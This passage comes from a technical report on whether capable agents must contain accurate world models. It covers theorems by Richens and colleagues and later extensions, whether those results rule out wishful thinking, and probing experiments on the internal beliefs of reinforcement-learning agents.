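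- the low bet, which is to begin by moving left, then make m tries and succeed at most k times;
- the high bet, which is to begin by moving right, then make m tries and succeed more than k times.

"Left" and "right" stand for any two different actions, used only to commit the agent to one of the bets at the start.

The agent can always return to s and has no deadline, so it can complete all m tries. Nothing it does between tries affects how many succeed. Each bet therefore has the same chance of winning as it would if the tries were m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P. The agent's first move shows which bet it treats as more likely to win.

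With P = 0.3 and 25 tries, the chances near the middle of the range are:

| k | Chance of winning the low bet | Chance of winning the high bet |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

As the observer raises k from 0, a perfect agent moves right while k is 6 or less and left once k reaches 7. The observer divides this switching point by the 25 tries and estimates P as 7/25 = 0.28.

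An agent with δ = 0.1 can choose the worse bet only if that bet's chance of success is at least 90% of the better one's. At k = 7 the agent can choose either bet, but at 6 and 8 it must choose the better one. It therefore switches at 7 or 8, and the observer's estimate is 0.28 or 0.32.

To get the general bound, let k* be the switching point. The condition on the agent's choices implies that the probability of at most k* successes and the probability of at least k* successes are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is about 0.47 for δ = 0.1. So k* can't be far out in either tail of the distribution.

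The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits how far k* can be from the mean number of successes. The probability that a random number lies t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same bound holds below the mean. This bound is compatible with the minimum probability only if t² is at most 1/(1 − δ). The number of successes has mean mP and standard deviation √(mP(1 − P)), so k* lies within √(mP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of mP. Dividing by m gives the error in the estimate of P. Each try uses two sub-goals and the opening move uses one, so the depth n is 2m + 1, and substituting (n − 1)/2 for m gives the theorem's formula.

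The bound is loose in this example. It allows an error of 0.097 at 25 tries, but the estimates of 0.28 and 0.32 are both within 0.02 of the true value. For long goals and a small δ, Richens and colleagues show that the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n.

The observer can get all the necessary information from the agent's opening moves, without watching it complete any of these goals. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, and the observer needs to vary k for each of them. The agent therefore has to be competent only on these goals, not on every goal of depth n.

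### What it means for a policy to contain a model

Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a model of the environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model. Their procedure derives the model from a policy and a goal. It avoids the ambiguity between beliefs and desires because the observer sets the goal and the theorem assumes that the agent is good at achieving it.

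The result also differs from Savage's theorem, which attaches probabilities to an agent's choices without showing that they match the world. One might be able to find beliefs and a utility function that fit a policy of acting at random, which requires no knowledge. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual probabilities.

In another version, the agent need not be competent in the real environment, only nearly optimal according to its own model of it. The same questions then recover that model, including any errors in it.

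In the main theorem, an agent "contains" a world model if its policy determines the model. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning, or that any part of its network stores the probabilities. A lookup table of the correct first move for every goal would also contain a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues say they make no claim about how the agent uses the model or what it knows in any deeper sense.

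Because the procedure uses only the policy, it works on an agent whose internal activations are inaccessible. However, it can miss knowledge. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly, a probe might find information that the agent's choices don't reveal.

Richens and colleagues conclude that any training method that produces a generally capable agent must lead the agent to learn a model of its environment, even if the method does not use an explicit one. If they are right, an agent can be general only in environments it can learn to predict.

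### Why one-step goals force nothing

The bound is useless at depth 1 because it requires dividing by zero. Richens and colleagues therefore analyzed separately what they call myopic agents, which pursue only immediate goals and must reach one of a set of target states on their next step, and proved that even a perfect myopic agent's policy places no limits on any transition probability.

To act perfectly, a myopic agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach each set of states. If every action in an environment has the same effect, all choices are equally good, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1.

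In the gamble, a myopic agent with the goal of getting the prize of 4 always takes the risky action, whether that action wins 10% or 90% of the time. With longer goals, the agent must compare the chance that a transition happens with the chance that it doesn't. The simplest such goal has one try and depth 3. The agent can meet it by moving left and then making the transition, or by moving right and then failing to make it, so its first move shows which outcome is more likely.

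One-step choices can be informative if the agent cares about amounts and not just about whether it reaches a target. An agent choosing between a sure payment of 1 and a chance at a prize of x can weigh the odds of winning against the sure payment.

### The experiment

To test the extraction in practice, Richens and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most 5 states. They trained agents on records of random movement lasting between 500 and 10,000 steps, with 10 agents for each length.

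They used a simplified procedure that compares streaks instead of counts. The agent chooses between a goal that needs a fixed number of successes in a row and one that needs k failures in a row. The observer raises k until the agent's choice changes, then solves for the probability at which the two streaks are equally likely.

| Maximum goal depth | Average error after 500 training steps | After 2,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
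|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions because they failed some goals completely at every depth, however long they had trained. This makes δ equal to 1 and the theorem's bound meaningless. The recovered models were still fairly accurate. Their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agents' average failure rate stayed within 4%. This is the same rate as in the theorem.

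The experiment tested the extraction procedure more than the claim that capable agents acquire models, because each agent was built to learn a model from its record and plan with it. The procedure then recovered a model without access to the original. The errors hardly fell beyond a depth of about 100, probably because the procedure had by then recovered everything the agent had learned. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations leaves a typical error of about 0.03, close to the 0.031 in the table. Supporting the broader claim would require recovering a model from a network trained only to achieve goals.

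### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed a deterministic agent that sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. It begins with agents that choose with some randomness, as many reinforcement-learning policies do. The observer now looks at which bet the agent is more likely to choose and finds the point where that preference switches.

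This works only if the failure rate is below one half. The two bets' chances of success add up to 1, so an agent that chooses between them with a coin toss succeeds half the time, at least half as often as the best possible agent. Its failure rate is therefore at most one half, even if it knows nothing about the transition. The bound is looser for random policies. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of 0.18 at depth 51 and 0.043 at depth 501, compared with 0.097 and 0.031 for deterministic policies.

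Cifuentes then proves that the same result holds when the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks the same. This is surprising, because such an agent never knows where it is. But the goals have no deadline, so the agent can complete its tries by acting at random until it happens to have taken the right action in the right state often enough. It may never find out that it has achieved the goal. Only its first action requires knowledge, because to choose it correctly the agent has to know which bet is more likely to succeed.

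Cifuentes expects that the result might fail if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly. The result also depends on the goals referring to true states. If they referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, all policies would be equally good and the agent would have no reason to learn the transition probabilities.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals on which the agent has to be competent. With 25 tries, the low and high bets together list about 34 million orders of success and failure as alternatives. Each of Cifuentes's simpler goals has only two alternatives, both streaks. With P = 0.3, one success is less likely than three failures in a row (0.34) but more likely than four (0.24). If an optimal agent chooses accordingly, P must be between 0.276 and 0.318. Longer streaks narrow the range further, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n,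 faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

However, the long streaks require the agent to choose correctly between two goals that it would almost never achieve, because the failure rate measures performance relative to the best possible agent. When P is 0.3, for example, 25 failures in a row happen about once in 7,500 attempts. Training on reward would provide very little feedback about choices between such unlikely goals. In the original version, by contrast, the better bet always succeeds at least half the time.

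### Average performance and memory

A trained agent is more likely to do well on average than on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) therefore replaces the worst-case failure rate with regret averaged over all the low and high bets, and allows random policies. The argument starts from a choice between two bets, where the regret is the probability that the agent chooses the worse bet, times the gap between the two chances of success, divided by the higher chance. For example, if one bet succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent that chooses the worse one 10% of the time has a regret of 0.1 × 0.5/0.75 = 0.067.

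Low average regret therefore means the agent rarely bets wrong, except when the two bets are almost equally good and a mistake adds little regret. The observer can then estimate each transition probability by adding up the agent's probability of choosing the high bet over all values of k.

Part of Nayebi's bound on the average error doesn't shrink with depth. The bound always exceeds the average regret, so for an agent with an average regret of 0.05, it stays above 0.05 at any depth. The bound also applies only to the average over all transitions, so the agent could still be badly wrong about a few of them.

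When the agent can't fully observe its environment, Nayebi states the goals in terms of observations. A test consists of a fixed series of actions and a possible result, such as "the light flashes twice". The agent bets on whether this result will occur, and the environment then carries out the actions. An agent with low average regret must bet correctly on most tests where the odds aren't close to even.

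These bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half. In the gamble, a perfect agent would bet against a win whether the chance was 0.1 or 0.4. Nayebi proves that even perfect bets on every test can leave the probabilities undetermined. Offering the agent a choice between the test and lotteries with different known chances of winning gives a finer estimate. If the gamble's chance is 0.1 and ten lotteries have chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect agent turns down only the first lottery in favor of the gamble. The estimate is the share of lotteries that the agent turns down, here one in ten, or 0.1. The average squared error of such estimates is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²), where K is the number of lotteries.

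Nayebi also proves that the agent needs a memory that works somewhat like a belief state. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but a certain result follows the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it has to bet the same way, and its regret averages 0.44 over the two however it bets. An agent with lower average regret must remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

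Similar reasoning applies to a machine that switches between a high-payout mode and a low-payout one without any visible sign. If the right bet depends on the mode, the agent has to keep track of the mode in its memory. Nayebi compares such persistent variables to building blocks of emotion, but doesn't claim that the agent feels anything. Another result is that if two agents do well on the same tests and remember nothing that the tests don't require, their memories must draw the same distinctions between histories, although they may encode them differently.

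The agent has to remember only what affects the bets, so it can treat two histories as identical if no bet depends on the difference between them. If the same answer is nearly always right, the agent can give that answer every time. The good regulator theorem has the same weakness. The assumption is also close to the conclusion. The agent doesn't choose the actions in a test, so doing well on the bets amounts to forecasting well, and it's less surprising that a good forecaster contains forecasts than that a good navigator does.

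*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, by Goyal and Yadav, takes a different approach to environments with hidden states. Goyal and Yadav assume that the observer can restart the environment to recreate the same history and question the agent about it repeatedly. They show that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. Recreating a long history exactly could take an enormous number of restarts, so they accept any history that produces nearly the same belief state. This adds a small, bounded error but makes the number of samples exponentially smaller. The result requires an optimal agent and an environment that can be restarted, which may rule out a robot in a factory, for example.

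### Models of part of the environment

Most agents don't need a model of every action in every state. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici, Richens and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the theorem that covers only an agent's affordances, the combinations of states and actions in which the action has its intended effect. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot whose hand is next to the block, but not for one across the room.

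The theorem allows the agent to fail badly on some tasks, as long as such failures are rare. Suppose that on at most 5% of tasks of depth 500, the agent's chance of success is more than 10 percentage points below the best possible. The bound then implies that the estimate of any one transition covered by the affordances has at least a 97% chance of being within 0.035 of the truth. The bound does not apply to the other transitions.

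The theorem also assumes that failing one task doesn't make the agent more likely to fail another. This is doubtful for an agent with a mistaken belief. If it overestimates the chance of one transition, it will tend to choose wrongly for several neighbouring values of k, and the observer infers the probability from those same choices.

Khetarpal and colleagues also experimented with a simulated robot arm, using a language model to predict the effects of actions. On a task with three blocks, a search that considered only affordances found a reward after 2.75 simulations on average, while a search over all actions found none in four. These experiments measured the search's efficiency and did not involve recovering a model from a policy.

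### Why a changed environment demands more than a new goal

In all these theorems the goals vary and the environment stays the same. Richens and Everitt had proved a related result in 2024 for changes in the environment, known as distribution shifts. They showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what and not just what tends to occur together.

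Suppose a lamp on the gambling machine is on whenever a play wins and off whenever it loses. The winning draw might switch on the lamp, or the lamp might switch on by chance and release the prize. Under both explanations, the risky action leads to "lamp on, prize paid" with probability 0.1 and to "lamp off, no prize" with probability 0.9. Because these transition probabilities are the same, each goal has the same best policy under both explanations, and no choice of goal can reveal which one the agent believes.

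Now suppose that an electrician wires the lamp so that it is always on. If the lamp releases the prize, every play wins and the agent should gamble. If the draw controls the lamp, the chance of a win is still 0.1 and the agent should play safe. An agent must know whether the lamp releases the prize or only signals the result of the draw to handle this change. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

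The model recovered by the goal-based theorems contains some causal knowledge, since its transition probabilities describe what happens when the agent takes an action. Nayebi shows that if the agent's choice of action works as an intervention in the environment, the model predicts the effects of such interventions. But it doesn't in general determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the agent plays one of two slot machines that each win 10% of the time, and loses. Whether the other machine would have won at that moment depends on whether their draws are linked, and the transition probabilities are the same whether or not they are.

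## Whether encoding a world model rules out wishful thinking

If an agent's policy determines accurate odds for its environment, there seems to be little room for odds that lean towards what the agent wants. This hopeful argument has four premises:

1. Capable agents perform well on many deep goals, meaning goals with many sub-goals in sequence.
2. Performing well on those goals fixes the environment's transition probabilities in the agent's policy.
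3. The agent stores those probabilities as a belief that stays the same whatever its goal is.
4. An agent with such a belief makes predictions that its wants do not bias.

All four have gaps, and the last can fail even if the other three are true.

### Goals that training leaves out

Richens and colleagues judge an agent by the goal on which it does worst compared with the best possible agent. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent can't meet any fixed standard of this kind at every depth, meaning for any number of sub-goals. For example, if an agent completes each sub-goal 90% as often as the best possible agent, its chance of success is 35% of the best possible over 10 independent sub-goals and 0.5% over 50.

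The proof covers deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the current state and goal. It shows that such an agent can't make up for a fixed failure rate by handling ever deeper goals. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the agent can still do well on goals up to a limited depth.

Lu and colleagues therefore check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In the gamble, their procedure would give the agent a choice between getting exactly r wins in n tries and getting exactly r + 1. With 24 tries and a true chance of 0.1, a perfect agent prefers one win to none, two wins to one, and two wins to three. Its preference switches at r = 2, which the procedure converts into an estimate of (2 + 0.5)/25 = 0.1. If the agent's choices are compatible with the true probability, the procedure certifies the transition.

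Lu and colleagues tried this on a maze with 625 states, putting a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when its goal was to write. This contrast is partly built in, because the procedure uses the true probabilities to decide which transitions to certify. They also make no claim about the uncertified transitions, where failures could come from poor planning or a wrong model.

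An agent could be wishful about anything its training goals don't depend on. Nayebi points out that, in general, no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. If the maze agent overestimates its chance of finding the pen, rewards for opening doors will not correct the error. To support the first premise for a given prediction, researchers would have to test the agent on goals that depend on that prediction.

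### Rare prizes and hidden states

Even on goals that training covers, the theorems allow the largest errors relative to the true probability when the outcome is rare. Suppose a machine pays 400 with probability 0.001, so a play is worth 0.4 on average. For a deterministic agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 501, the bound allows a probability estimate of 0.003. With that estimate, a play looks worth 1.2, so the agent would turn down a safe payment of 1 in order to play. If the agent chooses with some randomness, Cifuentes's weaker bound allows an estimate almost ten times the true value.

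The same bounds allow an estimate of 0, so they don't favour optimism, but they don't rule it out for long-shot prizes, where people might most expect it. Limiting the error to half the true probability would require goals with about 8,900 sub-goals.

The theorem that covers hidden states requires goals that refer to true states, but designers can often reward an agent only for what their instruments record. Cifuentes also leaves open which transitions an agent's policy would reveal in that case.

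An observer who assumes the agent is competent can also infer the wrong odds. An agent that gives up a safe payment of 1 for a 0.1 chance of 4 is making a mistake, but the same choice would be correct if the chance were 0.3. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, there is a false model of the world in which its behaviour counts as good. The second premise therefore needs evidence of how often the agent succeeds in the real environment, as well as a record of its choices.

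The version of the theorem that recovers an agent's own model, including its mistakes, could reveal that an agent is overconfident in the same way under every goal. But it assumes that the agent bases all its choices on one model, and a wishful agent may have a different model for each goal.

### Information, representation and use

Suppose a network plays safe when the prize in the gamble is 9.9 and plays risky when it is 10.1. An observer can work out that the network acts as if the chance of winning were about 0.1, so the policy contains this information. The network represents the chance if part of its internal activity encodes the 0.1 and would change if the odds did. It uses that representation if its choices depend on it, so that raising the encoded value to 0.3 would make the network gamble for a prize of 4.

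Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the agent contains the information in a world model. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, makes the same point about the earlier theorem on causal models. It also raises the question of whether the recovered model uses the network's variables or the observer's. An observer who asks about red and white balls will get an answer about red and white balls, even if the network uses different categories.

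Richens and colleagues argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because its policy is a function of those activations. But on any one occasion, the activations only have to determine one choice for one goal. An observer has to combine choices from many goals to recover a probability, so the network need not have computed that probability when making any of those choices.

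A network could instead hold a separate estimate for each goal. The argument that a wide range of prizes pushes an estimate towards 0.1 assumes that the network uses one estimate for every prize. Suppose a network puts its chance of winning at 0.1 when the prize is 4, at 0.14 when it is 7 and at 0.9 when it is 40. It correctly plays safe for the first two prizes and gambles for the third. Its estimates are wishful because they rise with the prize, but the reward does not push them to change because its choices are already correct.

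Limited capacity makes an agent less likely to store a separate answer to every question. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, 25 either-or questions about each transition require 50,000 separate answers, but a shared model needs only 2,000 probabilities. A shared model would also help with new goals, which Richens and colleagues suggest could explain why some systems can do tasks they were never trained on. These efficiency arguments make a shared model more plausible, but they are not part of the proof.

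Even an accurate, shared model doesn't guarantee that the agent will draw the right conclusions from it. Khetarpal and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm a perfect model of a block-stacking task and varied the accuracy of a separate list of the actions possible in each state. When the list was wrong and the agent had little time to search, it failed badly.

Experimenters could support the third premise by finding one internal quantity that the agent uses for many goals, changing it, and checking that the agent's choices under all those goals shift together. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because assuming that an agent will respond sensibly to such changes amounts to assuming it has a causal model. The worry is weaker if the experimenters measure the response instead of assuming it.

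### An agent that ranks plans correctly and is still wishful

The following counterexample to the fourth premise is this report's own, not a published result. An agent could store the true odds once and use them for every goal. For each plan, it would calculate the true chance of reaching its goal, then use the square root of that number as its estimate of success. It would choose the plan with the highest estimate.

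A larger number has a larger square root, so this agent ranks plans exactly as an accurate agent would. It achieves every goal as often as possible, applying the theorem to its choices recovers the true odds, and Lu and colleagues' procedure detects no error in any transition.

If the agent's goal is to win the gamble, it believes it has a 0.32 chance of winning, since √0.1 = 0.32. If its goal is to lose, it puts the chance of losing at √0.9 = 0.95, which leaves 0.05 for a win. Its estimate of a win therefore depends on its goal. The probabilities it gives to succeeding at the two opposite goals add up to 1.26 instead of 1.

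This bias is order-preserving, meaning it changes the agent's probabilities but not how it ranks its plans. As with state-dependent utility, we can't tell the difference from choices of this kind.

If the agent uses the square root only as a score for comparing plans, its real belief is the 0.1 it has stored. But if it also uses the score to tell an operator how likely a plan is to work, or to decide whether to arrange a backup, it is using the score as a biased forecast.

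The square root is an arbitrary choice, but Caplin and Leahy's model of wishful thinking has the same effect. Suppose success has utility 1, failure has utility 0 and the penalty for distorting beliefs has weight 1. Their agent then believes that a plan with a 0.1 chance of success has a 0.23 chance, and that one with a 0.9 chance has a 0.96 chance, but it still ranks the plans correctly.

Their agent chooses like a risk seeker. But when a goal can only succeed or fail, risk seekers and risk avoiders both choose the plan most likely to succeed. The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers only goals of this kind, so performance on them can't reveal a bias that acts like a taste for risk.

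### Biases that cost the agent reward

Training on goals corrects a bias that changes which plan ranks highest. The table compares four agents playing a machine that wins 10% of the time. The third column shows results from the test with low and high bets on the number of wins in 25 tries. A perfect agent gives an estimate of 0.08 on this test.

| How the agent forms its belief | Believed chance of a win, if winning is worth 1 | Observer's estimate from its bets | Choice between a prize of 4 and a safe 1 |
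|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 0.10 | 0.08 | safe |
| Square root of each plan's chance | 0.32 | 0.08 | risky |
| Caplin and Leahy's model, cost weight 1 | 0.23 | 0.08 | risky |
| Fixed belief that the machine wins 32% of the time | 0.32 | 0.32 | risky |

The bets expose only the agent with the fixed belief. For example, when it chooses between "at most five wins" and "more than five", it picks more than five and succeeds 3% of the time. The other bet would have succeeded 97% of the time.

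The square root is harmless only if the agent applies it after adding up the chances of each way a plan could succeed. Suppose the agent instead takes the square root of each chance and then adds the results. A plan with one way to succeed, which has a chance of 0.4, scores √0.4 ≈ 0.63. A plan with two ways to succeed, which can't both happen and have a chance of 0.15 each, scores 2 × √0.15 ≈ 0.77. The agent picks the second plan, although its true chance of success is only 0.3.

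Goals that involve amounts are a harder test. As the last column shows, both order-preserving biases make the agent give up a safe payment of 1 for a gamble worth 0.4. Nayebi's proposed lotteries can also reveal the bias. Offered ten lotteries with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the square-root agent turns down the first three, which gives an estimate of 0.3. But this works only if the agent uses the stated chances unchanged. If it also takes their square roots, it again ranks everything correctly, and the estimate goes back to 0.1.

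A more direct repair for the fourth premise is to reward the agent for accurate forecasts. With squared error, the average penalty is 0.137 for a forecast of 0.32 and 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1. This corrects the agent's reports, but the agent could still rely on a different figure internally when it chooses. Experimenters can also ask the agent for its chance of success under opposite goals and check whether the answers add up to 1.

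### What a capable agent can still get wrong

The argument still shows that wishful thinking can't often lead an agent to a much worse plan on the goals where it performs well. A competent general agent therefore can't simply treat a common event as three times as likely as it is, whatever its goal. It can still be wishful about rare events and untested goals, and in ways that leave its ranking of plans unchanged.

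A bias that does no harm in training can lead to bad decisions when the task changes. Suppose a maintenance robot has learned from goals that either succeed or fail, and that it overestimates its chance of success by taking the square root of the true probability. It must now either attempt a repair itself, with a 0.1 chance of success, or call an engineer who always succeeds but charges 0.8. A working machine is worth 1, so calling the engineer is worth 0.2 and attempting the repair is worth 0.1. The robot believes its own attempt is worth about 0.32, so it attempts the repair.

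## Tests inside trained reinforcement-learning agents

An agent that overestimates its chances by taking their square root wins as often as an accurate one, so detecting the bias requires looking at the network's internal activity. Several groups have examined this activity in agents trained on reward, mostly to see whether the networks form beliefs and how close those beliefs are to the ideal belief state.

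### Beliefs in networks that learn values

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, 2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate action values in small environments where the researchers could compute or approximate the ideal belief state. In the T-Maze, a sign at the start tells the agent whether a treasure worth 4 lies up or down at the far end of a corridor 50 or 100 squares long. The agent has to remember the sign until it gets there. In a harder version, it moves in a random direction 30% of the time, so it can't be sure of its position either. In the Mountain Hike, the agent climbs towards a summit and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude.

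The study measured the mutual information between the network's hidden state and the ideal belief state, which is how many bits one reveals about the other. An agent that plays the 50-square maze perfectly is equally likely to be in any of 102 states, so a hidden state that always identified the agent's state would carry log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and none with fewer than 5 earned the maximum reward. Mutual information and reward rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other environments.

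Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drift at random and have no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, the networks' information about the maze rose and their information about the drifting variables fell. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. Even so, with four drifting variables, which vary far more than the maze does, the networks still held more bits of information about them than about the maze.

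This is good evidence of selective modelling, but mutual information can't detect bias because it only measures how well an agent distinguishes situations. In the gamble with the light, the true chance of a win is 0.31 after a flash and 0.03 without one. Caplin and Leahy's wishful agent with a cost weight of 1 would put these chances at 0.96 and 0.60. It distinguishes the same two situations as an accurate agent, so both hold 0.83 bits about the true belief. In the T-Maze without random moves, an agent that remembers the sign also has nothing to be wishful about, since it is certain where everything is.

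Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, studied networks that take no actions and learn only to predict reward. In the task, which comes from experiments on mice, an odour is followed by a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, except on one trial in ten, when no reward comes. The network has to work out from the time elapsed whether a reward is still coming. Right after the odour, the probability that it is coming is 0.9. If no reward has arrived by the time half of them usually have, the probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.82, and after 2.8 seconds without a reward it is 0.

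Hennig and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned something like the ideal belief state, which covers 25 states. They fitted a linear readout from the activity of 50 units to the ideal beliefs, and it explained 67% of the variance in those beliefs, compared with 41% before training. They also decoded the true state from the activity almost as well as from the ideal beliefs. Finally, they compared how the activity and the ideal beliefs change over time. An odour affects the ideal belief state for longer than a reward does, and the same was true of every trained network but not of the untrained ones.

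The other two tests were less reliable. When the researchers carefully chose the starting weights of random networks and trained only the readouts, they could still recover both values and beliefs, so a probe can find beliefs in a network that has learned none. However, the activity of the best random networks took about 200 time steps to settle after an odour, whereas the ideal belief settles after 15. Conversely, trained networks with just two units predicted reward accurately, but their activity was much less belief-like.

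Tasks that require a decision may leave less room for such shortcuts. In *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference*, networks that had to choose between acting and waiting approached the ideal only when training changed their recurrent connections as well as the readout.

### What reward does to existing beliefs

Many systems learn to predict before they learn from reward. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, studied this sequence in small transformers and recurrent networks. The networks first learned to predict symbols from a hidden process with two parts. The researchers then trained them further, mostly on reward that depended on only one part, and measured what happened to the networks' knowledge of the other part.

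Transformers trained without weight decay, which constantly pulls a network's weights towards zero, kept most of their knowledge. Knowledge that helps predict the next symbol stayed above 90% of its original level, and knowledge that matters only for later symbols ended between 57% and 100%. The latter almost disappeared only when the researchers applied strong weight decay for 50,000 steps, ten times the usual length, and even then some training objectives preserved most of it.

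Lambrechts and colleagues found that their networks lost information about irrelevant variables during training, perhaps because the networks learned from reward alone and never had to predict those variables. No experiment has directly compared training on reward alone with training that includes prediction.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the networks still used the information they encoded. They swapped histories that differed only in details irrelevant to the reward, then checked whether the choice changed. The original networks responded to these differences. After training on reward with no penalty for departing from their earlier behaviour, networks in the simpler worlds chose the same one of several equally rewarded answers regardless of the differences, although a probe could still detect them. An accurate forecast inside a network may therefore be left over from earlier training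 and have no influence on what the agent does.

### Agents with distorted beliefs

Kumar, Manoogian and colleagues (2025), in *Neurocomputational Underpinnings of Suboptimal Beliefs in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, deliberately impaired agents' belief updating to model schizophrenia. The agent moves a bucket to catch bags that fall from a hidden helicopter. The bags land around the helicopter's position with a standard deviation of 20 units, on a line 300 units long.

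In one condition, the helicopter jumps to a new place on one trial in eight, so the agent should move the bucket when a bag lands far from it. In the other, the helicopter only drifts, but one bag in eight lands at random, so the agent should ignore a distant bag. Kumar and colleagues measured the share of each miss that the agent corrects. If a bag lands 100 units from the bucket and the agent moves the bucket 30 units towards the bag, the share is 0.3. After a large miss, the share should be close to 1 in the first condition and close to 0 in the second.

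The experiments varied four training settings, using 50 random starting points for each value. With a discount factor of 0.95, agents corrected distant misses in the first condition and mostly ignored them in the second. With a factor of 0.5, which makes later rewards count for much less, they corrected too little in the first condition and too much in the second. Weaker learning signals, random disruption of the network's memory and very short stretches of experience between updates also made agents worse at telling the conditions apart.

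Kumar and colleagues link these errors to the network's dynamics. Poorly performing agents had fewer unstable fixed points, which are activity patterns that would persist if left alone but can be dislodged by a small push. Having fewer of them may make it harder for a network to change its estimate quickly. However, the correlations were weak, between 0.1 and 0.2 for three of the settings and close to zero for memory disruption.

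Because the discount factor is part of the objective, this experiment shows that what an agent learns to value can change how it appears to update its beliefs. It is weak evidence about the beliefs themselves, because Kumar and colleagues inferred them from the agent's bucket placements. An agent that chases a stray bag may have misjudged the helicopter's position, or it may have learned a poor rule for placing buckets. The errors also have no preferred direction, since a bag to the left is worth as much as a bag to the right.

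Another approach is to infer beliefs and preferences together from behaviour. According to HealthExec's *neural network simulates rational thought processes*, researchers in Houston did this with a network trained on a foraging task and say they recovered its internal model and preferences. Their method, inverse rational control, assumes that the agent acts optimally given its beliefs and preferences. Without further assumptions, different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same choices, as with any inference from choices.

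### Forecasts that work as plans

The Sokoban network is the clearest case of a reward-trained agent that uses an internal forecast. Bush and colleagues' probes predicted its future moves far better from its activity than from the raw board. To test whether the agent acts on these forecasts, they built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one box. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter option.

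The researchers then altered the network's activity as it played. They added a probe's 32 weights for the answer "never" to the activity at the squares on the short route, and its weights for a direction to the activity at the start of the long route. This should make the network plan the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by that route, compared with adding weights from randomly initialised probes.

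| Layer altered | Agent walks the long path | With random lists | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The forecast therefore helps bring about what it predicts, as an intention does. This makes it hard to say what the intervention changed. Writing "never" on a square could remove the agent's intention to go there, or it could act like a false belief that the way is blocked. Either change would make the agent take the longer route.

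The plans also improve with more computation. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plan matched its later behaviour more closely. In some levels the network first planned an obvious route that would not work and then replaced it.

An early plan that assumes a way through might be wishful, or it might be the easiest route to compute. To find out, one could count how often early plans use a blocked gap and how often they avoid an open one. Bush and colleagues report an overall accuracy score that doesn't separate these errors, and they score plans against what the agent went on to do rather than what the walls allow.

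*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a six-layer transformer to predict records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The records had no subgoal labels, but a probe could identify the subgoals with about 50% accuracy from the middle of the network, compared with 30% from earlier layers. Because the training rewarded prediction rather than success, the result shows only that a network can represent another agent's goals.

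*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Probes on the models' activity could distinguish successful attempts from failures early on. These probes can't show whether reinforcement learning makes such a robot expect success more often than it achieves it, because they were trained on actual outcomes and so would tend to correct any overconfidence in the network.

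### The reward-swap test

A more decisive experiment would test trained networks by moving the prize from red to white. Two agents would learn in the same environment with opposite rewards, and the experimenters would compare their forecasts of the same chance event.

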